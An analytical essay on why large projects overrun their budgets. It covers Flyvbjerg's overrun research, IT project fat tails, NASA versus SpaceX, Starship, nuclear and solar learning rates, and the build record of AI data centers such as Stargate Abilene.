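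*Beyond Economies of Scale* (Sovacool and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the sample to 662 projects in 83 countries. Nuclear plants again did worst, costing about twice their estimates, and solar and transmission projects did best. The risk of overrun was also higher above roughly 1,560 megawatts, the output of one very large reactor. This fits the theory, but bespoke power plants also tend to be large, which makes the cause harder to isolate. The ranking of the technologies now looks fairly secure, but it is still unclear whether solar farms do well because their units repeat or because they are small, quick and simple.

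### The dispute over the baseline

Like the managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, the construction management researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected to Flyvbjerg's baseline. *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018) criticized a well-known 2002 paper on 258 transport projects, in which Flyvbjerg and two co-authors found an average cost overrun of 28 percent and blamed it largely on deliberate underestimation. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that planners have barely designed a project when politicians approve it, that its scope then grows for ordinary reasons, and that overruns look much smaller if researchers measure them from the contract that a builder signs. The two also argued that a gap between an early estimate and a final cost does not show that anyone lied.

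Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They defended measuring overruns from the decision to build and traced them to biased judgment, including underestimating how much the scope will change. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the same baseline in the 2026 paper and add that contract prices are also biased, because builders may bid too low to win the work.

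Flyvbjerg has the better argument for anyone deciding whether to fund a project, because the contract is signed too late to inform that decision. The contract price is the better baseline for judging the builders.

But the choice of baseline affects how modular projects compare with bespoke ones. Suppose a dam and a solar farm each finish 10 percent above their contract prices. The solar farm's estimate did not change between approval and contract, because the developer could look up panel prices in a catalog. The dam's estimate rose by 30 percent as engineers studied the rock. Measured from approval, the dam's overrun is 43 percent and the solar farm's is 10 percent, although both builders performed equally well. Part of the advantage of standard units may therefore be that planners can price them accurately before they commit. The sponsor of a bespoke project could gain some of that advantage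 by paying for more design work before deciding.

The argument about lying is harder to settle. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes optimism, an honest mistake, from strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of figures to win approval. He debated the question in 2003 with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who put more weight on optimism. They came to agree that both matter, and that deception matters more as political and organizational pressure rises. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low and was told that nothing would be built if they gave the true costs.

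Anecdotes like this show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes. If Flyvbjerg is right about deception, modular projects have another advantage, which is that their cost estimates are easier to check. Anyone can compare the price of a solar panel with the market, while only a few specialists can tell whether the estimate for a new kind of reactor is honest.

### Fat tails in IT projects

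Most IT projects stay within budget, but a minority go far over. Aaron Percival, who summarizes *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* in his newsletter, reports that only about 41 percent of the IT projects went over budget, one of the lowest shares of any project type. Those that ran more than 50 percent over exceeded their budgets by an average of 453 percent, so they cost about five and a half times their estimates. If these projects are 18 percent of the total and IT projects overall cost an average of 1.73 times their estimates, the other 82 percent must have cost about 12 percent less than planned on average.

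The group's early paper *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found this pattern in 1,471 projects, which cost $167 million on average and were mostly for American public agencies. The average overrun was only 27 percent, but one project in six overran by an average of 200 percent. In one example, the clothing company Levi Strauss planned to replace its patchwork of national computer systems for less than $5 million. Walmart, a customer, required the new system to connect to Walmart's own. During the changeover, Levi Strauss could not fill orders and had to close three distribution centers for a week. The company took a charge of $192.5 million.

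*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed analysis, with cost data for 4,677 projects. The median project came in exactly on budget, but the mean overrun was 1.8 times the budget and the largest was 280 times. That overrun was on a small job to customize a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The researchers left out canceled projects because organizations seldom keep final figures for them, so the sample probably misses some of the worst failures.

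In the earlier paper, overruns above twice the estimate follow a power law with a density exponent of 2.3. Subtracting 1 gives 1.3, which is comparable with the α of the 2026 paper. At that value, about 41 percent of the projects that pass a given overrun also pass twice that overrun. The mean is finite, but the variance is infinite. Percival gives the newer estimate for IT as 0.92, which would make the mean infinite too. The earlier paper also reports values equivalent to an α below 1 when the tail starts somewhere between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. The evidence for very fat tails is therefore good, but whether the mean is infinite depends on where the analyst starts the tail.

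The 2022 paper proposes interdependence, the property that the theory of modules is about, as a cause. The researchers simulated a system of 300 components. Half had no connections, one could affect 75 others, and another could affect 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget by a random amount, and every component downstream of it had the same overrun. The total costs followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the exponent for real projects.

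This shows that links between components can turn one fault into an extreme overrun, but not that they caused the overruns in real projects. The researchers let the first fault reach 280 times a component's planned cost, a limit they took from the worst project in their data, and passed it on without reducing it. The resulting power law began at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in real projects.

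Two other results complicate the idea that shorter and more standard projects are safer. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that each additional year of duration raised the average cost risk of public-sector IT projects by 4.2 percentage points, as the theory predicts, but in the larger 2022 sample, overruns did not differ significantly between short, medium and long projects. *Overspend?* also found that 24 percent of projects using standard software were outliers that ran more than 25 percent over budget, compared with 18 percent of all projects. This is probably because buyers change the standard product or connect it to non-standard old systems, and buying a repeated unit does not help much when the difficulty is in fitting it in.

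Planners often forecast a new project from a reference class, a group of similar completed projects, so a forecast for an AI training run depends on which class it belongs to. If it belongs with IT projects, its sponsors should expect a good chance of finishing near the budget and perhaps a one-in-five chance of a large, possibly enormous, overrun. If it belongs with solar farms, they can plan on a result close to the estimate. The database has no separate category for training runs or data centers, so it cannot show which class is right.

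IT projects are also only loosely comparable to a training run. The median approved budget in the 2022 sample was $0.7 million and the largest was $594 million, so none was approved as a billion-dollar project. Tail shapes did not differ significantly between small, medium and large projects, which gives some reason to extrapolate to bigger ones, but the "large" third consists mostly of modest business systems. Many of these projects struggle because users disagree about what they want or resist the change, and a pretraining run has no such users.

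Developers can also fix the amount of computing for a training run in advance and stop when they have used it up. The run may then stay on budget and produce a disappointing model, which would count as a success in a table of cost overruns. But a training run does have the interdependence that, according to the 2022 paper, causes extreme overruns.

### Projects that only seem unique

Project managers often mistake their projects for one-offs, so the same judgment about frontier training deserves scrutiny. Flyvbjerg calls this tendency to see a project as more singular than it is "uniqueness bias". It can be an honest mistake or a sales technique, since new things attract funding more easily than copies. The profession also encourages it, because the Project Management Institute, the field's largest professional body, defines a project as an effort to create something unique.

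In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun 5 percentage points higher on average. They then compared the 59 projects that scored seven or more with 6,219 others, and found a similar earlier project in the same organization or industry for each of the 59. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although his company had already installed the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

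*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), the working paper behind the article, gives details that weaken the result. Only 167 of the projects had usable cost data, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points per point on the scale. Perceived uniqueness had no significant relationship with delays or benefits, although the benefits data covered only 38 projects. The paper reports a more striking difference in extreme overruns, with a 37 percent risk of running at least 76 percent over budget for projects that scored ten and a 1 percent risk for those that scored one, though its published coefficients give about 30 percent for a ten.

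Cause and effect are uncertain too, because the managers gave their scores after the projects had ended. A manager whose project went badly over budget has a good reason to remember it as unlike any other. In the working paper, the researchers acknowledge that their statistics cannot rule this out, although they think other evidence points against it. The published article is less careful and states that "the uniqueness bias was the cause of the overruns." Managers also gave higher scores to projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design, so the scores may partly measure real difficulty. The researchers reply that none of these features predicted extreme overruns after they controlled for the score.

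Their test of uniqueness is also easy to fail, because a single other project with a similar scope is enough, and with thousands of candidates the researchers will nearly always find one. They apply the same reasoning to the Apollo program, whose leaders at NASA insisted that earlier American and Soviet flights had already supplied the basic knowledge for a Moon landing. But a project can learn from many earlier ones and still be bespoke, as Apollo was when it landed the first people on the Moon with hundreds of earlier flights to draw on.

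The practical advice is sounder than the statistics. When a project has no close comparison, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend breaking it into parts that may each have one. Another method came from a Swedish official who in 2004 had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear plants and storing the waste. No country had done this as a planned program, and Flyvbjerg at first said he couldn't help because he had no data. The official suggested using the overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, because a job with almost no track record could hardly be less risky than building a road. Sweden adopted the approach and could raise the nuclear industry's payments later as it learned more.

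The newer data allow a rough check of that reasoning. The 16 nuclear decommissioning projects in the 2026 database average 1.34, between bridges at 1.26 and railways at 1.39, so transport was a fair guide to the cost risk of dismantling plants. Nuclear waste storage averages 3.33, so the transport-based minimum was correct for that part of the job but far too low to use as a budget.

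## Comparisons within one industry, from rockets to power plants

A solar farm and an Olympic Games differ in so many ways that the gap between their overruns cannot show that repetition is the cause. Comparing projects within one industry removes some of the other differences. For example, two rockets that carry satellites to the same orbit are subject to the same physics and serve many of the same customers. If one builder keeps improving a single design while another starts afresh for each mission, a difference in their results is better evidence about the effect of their approaches. However, an industry has few builders, and they seldom differ in only one way.

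### NASA's missions and SpaceX's

Ansar and Flyvbjerg compared spaceflight programs using data on 203 missions, 181 by NASA and 22 by SpaceX. In their account, NASA mostly pursued large special missions while SpaceX built a platform. SpaceX made major upgrades to its Falcon 9 rocket in 2013, 2015 and 2018, for example, and took its Merlin engine through six versions.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
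| Mean cost overrun | 90.0% (118 missions) | 1.1% (16 missions) |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Average time from commitment to first successful launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57.2% (122 missions) | 39.8% (15 missions) |
| Share of missions late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |

SpaceX's missions stayed much closer to budget than NASA's. They also flew sooner because SpaceX planned shorter projects, not because it kept to its schedules. Its missions were late at least as often as NASA's, and the difference in average schedule overrun is not statistically significant. The averages imply that SpaceX planned to launch in about three years and took four, while NASA planned to launch in a little over four years and took nearly seven.

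The study's most persuasive comparison concerns the Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX spent about $390 million developing it, including $90 million on its small predecessor, Falcon 1. NASA checked that figure and estimated that developing the rocket itself would have cost the agency between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion. The comparison is between an actual cost and a hypothetical one, but both are for the same rocket.

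The overrun figures are much weaker. For NASA, Ansar and Flyvbjerg compared the final cost with the agency's own estimate at the final investment decision. For SpaceX, they compared what the customer finally paid with the price in the contract. From the mid-2000s NASA bought much of this work at fixed prices. If SpaceX signs a fixed-price contract for $100 million and spends $150 million, it bears the extra cost, the customer still pays $100 million, and the study records no overrun. SpaceX's 1.1 percent overrun therefore shows that customers paid about what they had agreed to pay, but it is little evidence of how well SpaceX predicted its own costs.

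Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the baselines favor SpaceX, but they think the gap is too wide for accounting to explain. They concluded from the company's revenue and fundraising that it could not have sold launches at a tenth of their cost and stayed solvent. This is a good argument that SpaceX is cheap, but it doesn't support the overrun figure, because a company can lose money on several contracts without going bankrupt.

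Later contracts help to separate the two explanations. NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop Moon landers at fixed prices, and neither company has yet built a lander that it could repeat. The agency's auditor, NASA OIG, credits the fixed-price contracts with controlling costs. The SpaceX contract has grown by 6 percent and the Blue Origin contract by less than 1 percent, partly because NASA negotiated changes that cost the government nothing, according to the passage quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026). Both landers are behind schedule. So a customer can have a small cost overrun on a new and difficult machine, even without repetition, if someone else pays the unexpected costs.

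A fixed price protects the customer only as far as the contractor can afford the losses. NASA also bought deliveries of instruments to the Moon at fixed prices, mostly from small and fairly new companies. In June 2024 NASA OIG reported that these missions' costs had risen by $208.2 million and that orders were delayed by an average of at least 14 months. The average time from contract to launch had reached 44 months instead of the expected 30, a schedule overrun of 47 percent, which is between the averages for SpaceX and for NASA's own missions.

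The missions in the study also differ in what they include. NASA's Mars Observer, a probe that Ansar and Flyvbjerg use as an example of the bespoke approach, carried eight scientific instruments worth $479 million. SpaceX's customers often bring a finished satellite and pay for the launch. If an instrument is harder to build than expected, a NASA science mission runs over budget, but the same problem in a customer's satellite never appears in SpaceX's record. The university press release *Space missions* (Jensen, 2022) quotes Flyvbjerg as saying that SpaceX is ten times cheaper and twice as fast "on comparable missions", which overstates how comparable the missions are.

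Sixteen missions is a small sample, but the difference in overruns is too large to be due to chance. The bigger problem is that all 16 come from one company, so any other peculiarity of SpaceX, such as its founder's taste for risk, could account for part of its success. Ansar and Flyvbjerg call their research design exploratory, which is a fair description. Their account of SpaceX's speed also misdates Falcon 1's first successful launch to March 2006. Their own timeline lists a failure in that year, two more failures after it and the first success in 2008.

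The Space Shuttle is an awkward case for Ansar and Flyvbjerg's theory. It flew 135 times, and the program cost $221 billion in 2012 prices, or about $1.6 billion per flight. By their figures, the Shuttle cost 11 times as much per kilogram delivered to low orbit as the Saturn V, the rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon in a program they call a genuine one-off. They count the Shuttle as bespoke because NASA could not update it. That is a reasonable point about learning, but it means their "bespoke" category includes a vehicle that flew for thirty years, and that the Saturn V's size did more to lower the cost per kilogram than the Shuttle's repeated flights did.

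### A platform's next generation

In 2022 Ansar and Flyvbjerg presented Starship, SpaceX's much larger and fully reusable rocket, as the next step of the same platform. They expected it to combine the reusability of Falcon 9 with the lifting power of the larger Falcon Heavy, and to carry people. They also said the platform was close to returning humans to the Moon. Starship's development since then is a useful test because the rocket changed while the company and its methods stayed the same.

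Starship has been slow and expensive to develop. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on it, compared with roughly $400 million on Falcon 9, according to Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*, which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Starship's total is nearly 40 times Falcon 9's and not far below the $21.2 billion that Ansar and Flyvbjerg report for the Space Launch System, NASA's own heavy rocket, from 2011 to 2021. These totals show that a company with an excellent platform can still face the costs of a special design when it moves to a new generation. They aren't evidence that SpaceX has become inefficient, because Starship is more ambitious than either of the other rockets and some of the money went into facilities for building many Starships.

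SpaceX carried out 11 test flights between 2023 and October 2025, several of which ended in explosions. Engineers made hundreds of design changes in response and then produced a third version that Charlie Cox, the program's director of engineering, called "basically a clean-sheet design". Hans Koenigsmann, a former SpaceX vice president, pointed out that preparing for mass production early carries the risk of standardizing too soon. If the company builds the factory before it has settled on the product, every change to the rocket also requires a change to the factory.

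Starship's third version first flew in May 2026 and reached orbit in September, on the program's 14th flight. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that it released 26 working communications satellites, although SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to about three after an engine failed. On the 15th flight, in November, SpaceX planned to catch both stages with the launch tower (CBS News, *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket*, 2026). The tower caught the upper stage, but the booster ran short of propellant and came down at sea. NASA's Space Launch System, by contrast, reached orbit on its first launch, in November 2022.

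SpaceX's method accepts failures, keeps them affordable, and uses them to gather information. It depends on flying hardware that the company can afford to lose. NASA could not have destroyed several Space Launch System rockets to find their flaws.

Repetition has worked better inside the rocket. The booster has 33 engines of the same kind and the upper stage has six. On the September flight, one engine on each stage shut down early, and the rocket still reached orbit. The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026) reports that the upper stage also lost an engine on the May flight and still completed most of its objectives. The engines fit the definition of a module fairly well, because the others can make up for one that fails.

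None of this has yet helped with the Moon landing. SpaceX would have missed the planned date of June 2027, and NASA has moved it to 2028. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX's Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026) describes the new date as uncertain too. A lunar mission requires SpaceX to refuel one Starship from others in orbit, which takes several launches in fairly quick succession. The company told investors in its filing that it had never attempted this. A good record with one repeated unit is little evidence that a company can complete a step nobody has taken before.

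### What a cheap failure looks like

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth, lost 26 satellites on 28 October 2014 when an Antares rocket exploded. The Antares was only on its fifth flight, as the company's co-founder, Marshall, wrote the same day in *Space is hard*, and new rockets fail more often than established ones. Losing 26 satellites at once would have put most satellite operators out of business. But Planet Labs' satellites were the size of a shoebox and weighed about 5 kilograms each, so the company lost about 130 kilograms of hardware in total.

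The company began to arrange another flight almost immediately, and about half its employees started building satellites, according to *Antares rocket failure pushes tiny satellite company to hitch ride with SpaceX* (2014). Nine days after the explosion it had two replacements. Planet Labs' *Two More Doves in Space* explains that engineers had fitted 14 technology tests into the pair, repeating hardware improvements and experiments from the lost group. Two satellites could not take all the pictures that the lost 26 would have taken, but the company quickly regained the chance to learn what it had planned to learn from them, which mattered more at that stage.

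Mars Observer, by contrast, was a single spacecraft that NASA planned and developed over 17 years, spending more than $1.3 billion in 2000 prices. Controllers lost contact in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, and NASA had no second probe to send. A swarm of small satellites could not have replaced the mission, because the probe's instruments could do far more than a shoebox-sized satellite with a camera. But an organization that relies on one spacecraft has to get nearly everything right the first time.

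Small units can still fail together. GoGeomatics' *Antares rocket failure slows Planet Labs' Earth observation cubesat deployment* reports that Planet Labs planned a constellation of 100 satellites and could lose up to 10 percent of them without any effect on its capability. That margin is sensible if satellites fail one by one, but Planet Labs put 26 on one rocket and lost more than a quarter of the planned number when it failed. Spaceflight Now's *Planet Labs takes rash of launch failures in stride* reports that the company lost eight more on a SpaceX rocket in June 2015 but had a new batch on the space station by that August. Using several different rockets probably protected the company as much as the small size of its satellites did.

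### Repetition underground

Railways offer another comparison within one industry, this time with a different contract. In *Bent Flyvbjerg, Author Of How Big Things Get Done Talks Pumped Hydro*, Barnard reports Flyvbjerg as saying that urban railways cost on average 40 to 45 percent more than planned, but that the team extending the Madrid metro finished on budget and on schedule, in half the usual time and at half the usual cost.

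The managers worked out the best length of tunnel for one boring machine and its crew to dig, divided the route into sections of that length, and hired as many machines as they needed, up to eight at once. They used nearly the same design for every station instead of commissioning a famous architect for each one, so crews could improve from station to station. They dug each station from the surface and then covered it, which is simpler than excavating it from below.

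But the team also did several things unrelated to repetition. It persuaded residents to accept work around the clock in return for four years of disruption instead of eight or ten. It also kept much of the construction risk with the client and avoided contracts that would encourage lawsuits. This is the opposite of NASA's fixed-price approach, and on Flyvbjerg's account it worked just as well. Since good results can apparently go with either kind of contract, contract form alone is less likely to explain the successes. Flyvbjerg also chose Madrid because it was an outlier, so it shows what is possible when planners standardize their stations rather than what usually happens.

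In the same interview, Flyvbjerg suggests that digging, rather than a lack of repetition, explains many overruns. Power lines and high-speed railways both consist of similar sections laid end to end, but power lines mostly follow the surface and stay close to budget, while high-speed railways need tunnels and bridges and do much worse. Anyone who digs a long tunnel will meet rock that nobody has seen before. Pumped hydroelectric storage, which pumps water uphill and later releases it through turbines, has the same problem. Barnard points out that developers can buy the pumps and control systems off the shelf but must also drive a tunnel through up to eight kilometers of rock. Batteries serve the same purpose and come in standard containers. A project can therefore consist almost entirely of standard parts and still get most of its risk from the one part that depends on the site.

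### Reactors that became more expensive

France's nuclear program was close to an ideal test of whether repetition lowers costs. From the 1970s to the 1990s, a single state-owned utility built 58 reactors of one basic type, in standard series and under stable rules. But Arnulf Grubler, in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010), found that construction costs rose substantially over the program, even after adjusting for inflation. Repetition alone is clearly not enough to keep costs from rising.

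Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque reached a milder conclusion in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015). They used figures that France's national auditor had published in the meantime, which showed a smaller cost increase than Grubler had estimated. They also found that builders learned by repeating the same reactor model, but that the utility's move to larger models raised costs. The French program was thus a series of repetitions interrupted by redesigns. Starship's development follows a similar pattern, since with each new generation the builders lose some of what they learned from the one before.

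American utilities repeated designs much less. They ordered plants from several manufacturers and had different engineering firms adapt them to each site, often while safety rules were changing. Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that later American plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from what they call soft factors, such as supervising labor, rather than from the reactor hardware. Making identical reactor vessels in a factory would not have removed that part of the increase, because it arose on the building site.

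Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus argued in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) that data from France and the United States had made researchers too pessimistic about nuclear costs. They gathered costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. Costs rose much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea, where builders repeated standard designs. The paper concludes that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear technology.

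In a sharp 2017 reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected to how Lovering and colleagues handled early demonstration reactors and to their use of "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night. This measure leaves out interest on money borrowed during construction. For a reactor that takes ten years instead of five, interest can be a large part of the total cost, so overnight cost omits much of the cost of delay. It is still a fair way to measure whether builders are getting better at the work itself. The South Korean experience probably does show that repetition can help with reactors, but it comes from one country with an unusually steady program and doesn't negate the American and French records.

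### Why solar panels became cheap

No reactor program has come near solar panels' learning rate of about 20 percent over a comparable number of doublings. Repetition is only part of the reason. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), broke the cost of a panel into its components and traced what changed between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency, meaning more electricity from the same area, accounted for almost a quarter of the decline. Research was the most important underlying cause over the whole period, and larger factories became more important after 2001. The panels stayed small while the factories grew, so the industry benefited from both small units and economies of scale.

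Wilson, Grubler, Bento and colleagues (2020) looked for the same advantage across many energy technologies in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*. They ranked technologies by the size and cost of a single unit, from smart thermostats and solar panels to large power plants and carbon capture facilities. Technologies with smaller units tended to spread faster, have higher learning rates and carry less risk per investment. This evidence is broader than a contrast between panels and reactors, but a correlation with size cannot show whether the advantage comes from smallness, simplicity or repetition.

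In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt classify technologies by how complex their design is and how much builders must customize them for each user or place. A solar panel is simple and standard, while a nuclear plant is complex and needs a lot of customization. They argue that complexity slows learning because many parts have to work together, and that customization slows it because lessons from one place don't fully apply in the next.

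Projects that are either simple or standardized, but not both, help show which property matters more. Aircraft are complex but standardized, and Wright's original figures show that their builders learned quickly. Insulating old houses is simple, but crews have to measure and cut for each one because every house is different. If aircraft improve faster than insulation, standardization matters more than simplicity. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested that directly, but the aircraft record shows that builders can improve through repetition even when the unit is complex.

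### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor is a nuclear reactor that produces up to about 300 megawatts, less than a third as much as a typical large one. Developers hope to build these reactors mostly in factories. "Modular" can mean that workers assemble one reactor from large factory-made sections, or that a utility installs several identical reactors side by side. Builders learn mostly by repeating the whole reactor, so customers have to keep ordering the same design.

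If cost rises with the two-thirds power of output, as with the tanks discussed earlier, the first 77-megawatt reactor costs about 2.35 times as much per megawatt as a 1,000-megawatt one. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the 14th small reactor would match the large one's cost per megawatt. With a rate of 10 percent, it would take about 280 reactors, and with 5 percent about 100,000. These figures assume that the large reactor does not improve and that small reactors have no other savings, such as simpler safety systems or lower interest, so they exaggerate the difficulty. The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

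The American company NuScale had the country's most advanced project. A Utah-based group of public utilities planned to install six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors at a federal laboratory in Idaho. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The partners blamed higher interest rates and higher prices for steel and other materials. Too few utilities signed up to buy the power, and the partners canceled the project in November 2023, before construction began.

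The NuScale cancellation showed how hard it is to start a series of reactors. The first customer pays for the most expensive unit, while later customers get most of the benefit, so each utility has a reason to let another go first. Solar panels avoided this problem because early buyers could buy just a few for satellites or remote cabins, where they were worth the price, whereas the smallest useful order for a NuScale plant was several billion dollars. The cancellation doesn't show that the reactors would have failed technically, and stopping before construction was much cheaper than stopping halfway.

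A few first units exist, but no small reactor design has yet been built in a series long enough to show whether costs fall. Russia has operated two small reactors on a barge since 2020, but it chose a different reactor for its next barges. China put a gas-cooled plant with two small reactors into commercial operation in December 2023, about eleven years after construction began. In 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington, near Toronto, with completion planned for 2030.

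Ontario is budgeting for its later reactors to cost less than the first. The province expects to pay C$6.1 billion for the first reactor, C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four will share and C$20.9 billion in total. That leaves C$13.2 billion for the other three, or C$4.4 billion each, 28 percent less than the first. If all the saving comes from learning, the implied learning rate is close to 20 percent, about the same as for aircraft and solar panels. That is much better than the record of large reactors suggests. If the later units cost as much as the first, the program would cost about C$26 billion, a quarter more than planned.

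### What can and cannot be separated

Laid side by side, the cases differ in more than repetition. The judgments about simplicity and maturity in the table are rough.

| Case | Same unit repeated | Simple unit | Mature technology | Who pays for surprises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Yes, 135 flights | No | No | NASA | Very high cost per flight |
| Falcon 9 | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly SpaceX | Cheap, but late |
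| The two lunar landers | Not yet | No | No | Mostly the companies | Little growth in contract cost, but late |
| Madrid metro | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Mostly the client | On budget and on time |
| French reactors | Yes, in series | No | Partly | State-owned utility | Learning within models, higher cost for new ones |
| Solar farms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Close to budget |

The effect of contract form is the easiest to separate. The lunar landers show that a fixed-price contract can produce a small recorded overrun even without repetition, so the overrun figures of 90 percent and 1.1 percent are weak evidence about platforms. But contract form cannot explain why Falcon 9 was so cheap to develop, because someone had to pay the engineers under any contract, so SpaceX's low cost is better evidence for its way of working than its low overrun is.

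Simplicity less clearly separates the projects whose costs fell or stayed low from the rest. Builders can learn from repeating complex designs, as they did with Falcon 9 and aircraft, which became cheaper or stayed cheap. But the Shuttle and the American reactors show that complexity can easily prevent learning, especially when builders cannot change the design or when the site and the rules keep changing. There is no good example of a simple unit that was built only once at great expense, so the data cannot show how solar farms would perform without repetition.

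Maturity is the hardest to separate, because repetition helps produce it. A fair test would compare the first few units of a repeatable design with the first few units of a special one. The limited evidence suggests that repeatable designs also begin badly. The first three Falcon 1 rockets failed, Starship needed 14 flights to reach orbit, and NuScale's planned first plant became too expensive to build. The advantage comes later, if the builders keep the same design and don't run out of money.

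Like the rocket builders and the French utility, frontier AI developers work on a complicated product and replace it with a bigger or different one every year or so. How much they gain from repetition will depend on how much of each generation they carry over into the next and how cheaply they can fail.

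## The building record of AI data centers

The data center should be easier to repeat than anything else a frontier developer needs. Some halls took little more than a year to build and began operating while the rest of the campus was still under construction. But later halls have not clearly gone up faster than earlier ones, and the electricity supply often takes longer than the buildings. Few developers publish the cost estimates that would show whether they stayed within budget.

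### Which parts of a campus repeat

A gigawatt campus can draw as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. One of the best documented is in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built eight buildings there, each with room for about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each building has 103 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by the research organization Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling and other needs typically add about 30 percent.

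| Part | What repeats | What builders must fit to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and racks | Thousands of identical units from a factory | Very little |
| Halls | The same building several times | Foundations and layout |
| Cooling | Rows of identical chillers or fans | The type and number, which depend on climate and water |
| On-site generation | Rows of turbines, engines or fuel cells | The gas pipeline and the air permit |
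| Grid connection | Some standard equipment | The substation, large transformers and any new lines |
| Land and permission | Nothing | Zoning, water rights and local consent |

Most of the money spent on an AI data center goes to the parts that repeat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026) reports a similar estimate from a talk by an executive at the engineering company Bechtel, with $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for construction. The total cost can therefore hide a badly run building project. If the chips cost what the developer expected and everything else cost twice as much as expected, the whole project would run only about 30 percent over budget.

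At least six of the seven Stargate sites use closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). This makes them less dependent on the local water supply, but it uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, which adds to the harder problem of finding power.

### Abilene, building by building

Crews began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024. Epoch AI's dates for the buildings are partly estimates, especially for the third, fourth, seventh and eighth.

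| Buildings | In operation by | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | 824 MW |

The first building took 16 months and the whole campus took 29. By the time the last two buildings opened, the other six had run for a combined total of about 37 building-months, equal to nearly five months of computing by the full campus.

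IEEE Spectrum has reported that Crusoe cut its building time from between 30 and 36 months to about 12. Abilene supports that figure only if the count runs from September 2024, when Crusoe began vertical construction of the first two buildings, to September 2025, when it announced that they were operational. Those dates come from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. Counting from land clearing adds about four months, and Epoch AI's evidence indicates that the second building was not fully running until December 2025. By that count, the pair took almost 19 months, which is still fast compared with 30 to 36 if the older figure counts from a similar starting point.

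The next two buildings don't seem to have been built faster. Crusoe started them in March 2025, and its permits listed a finishing date of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating in late May, but Cleanview cites a June press release from Crusoe that implied they were still not online. They took at least 14 months instead of 12, or at least about 1.2 times as long as planned.

One likely reason is that Crusoe overlapped the buildings so much that it had little time to apply lessons from one to the next. The fourth building already had a roof when the first opened. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that faults in power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time during the first winter. By mid-January the third building appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment, so lessons from that winter came too late to change that building cheaply.

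Epoch AI's dates can't settle how much the builders learned, because it estimated some of them by assuming, reasonably, that the buildings progress at the same rate. It chose late May for the third and fourth buildings partly because that would give them the same 16 months as the first. For the eighth, it looked at how far along the building was in March and added the seven months that the third building had needed from a similar stage.

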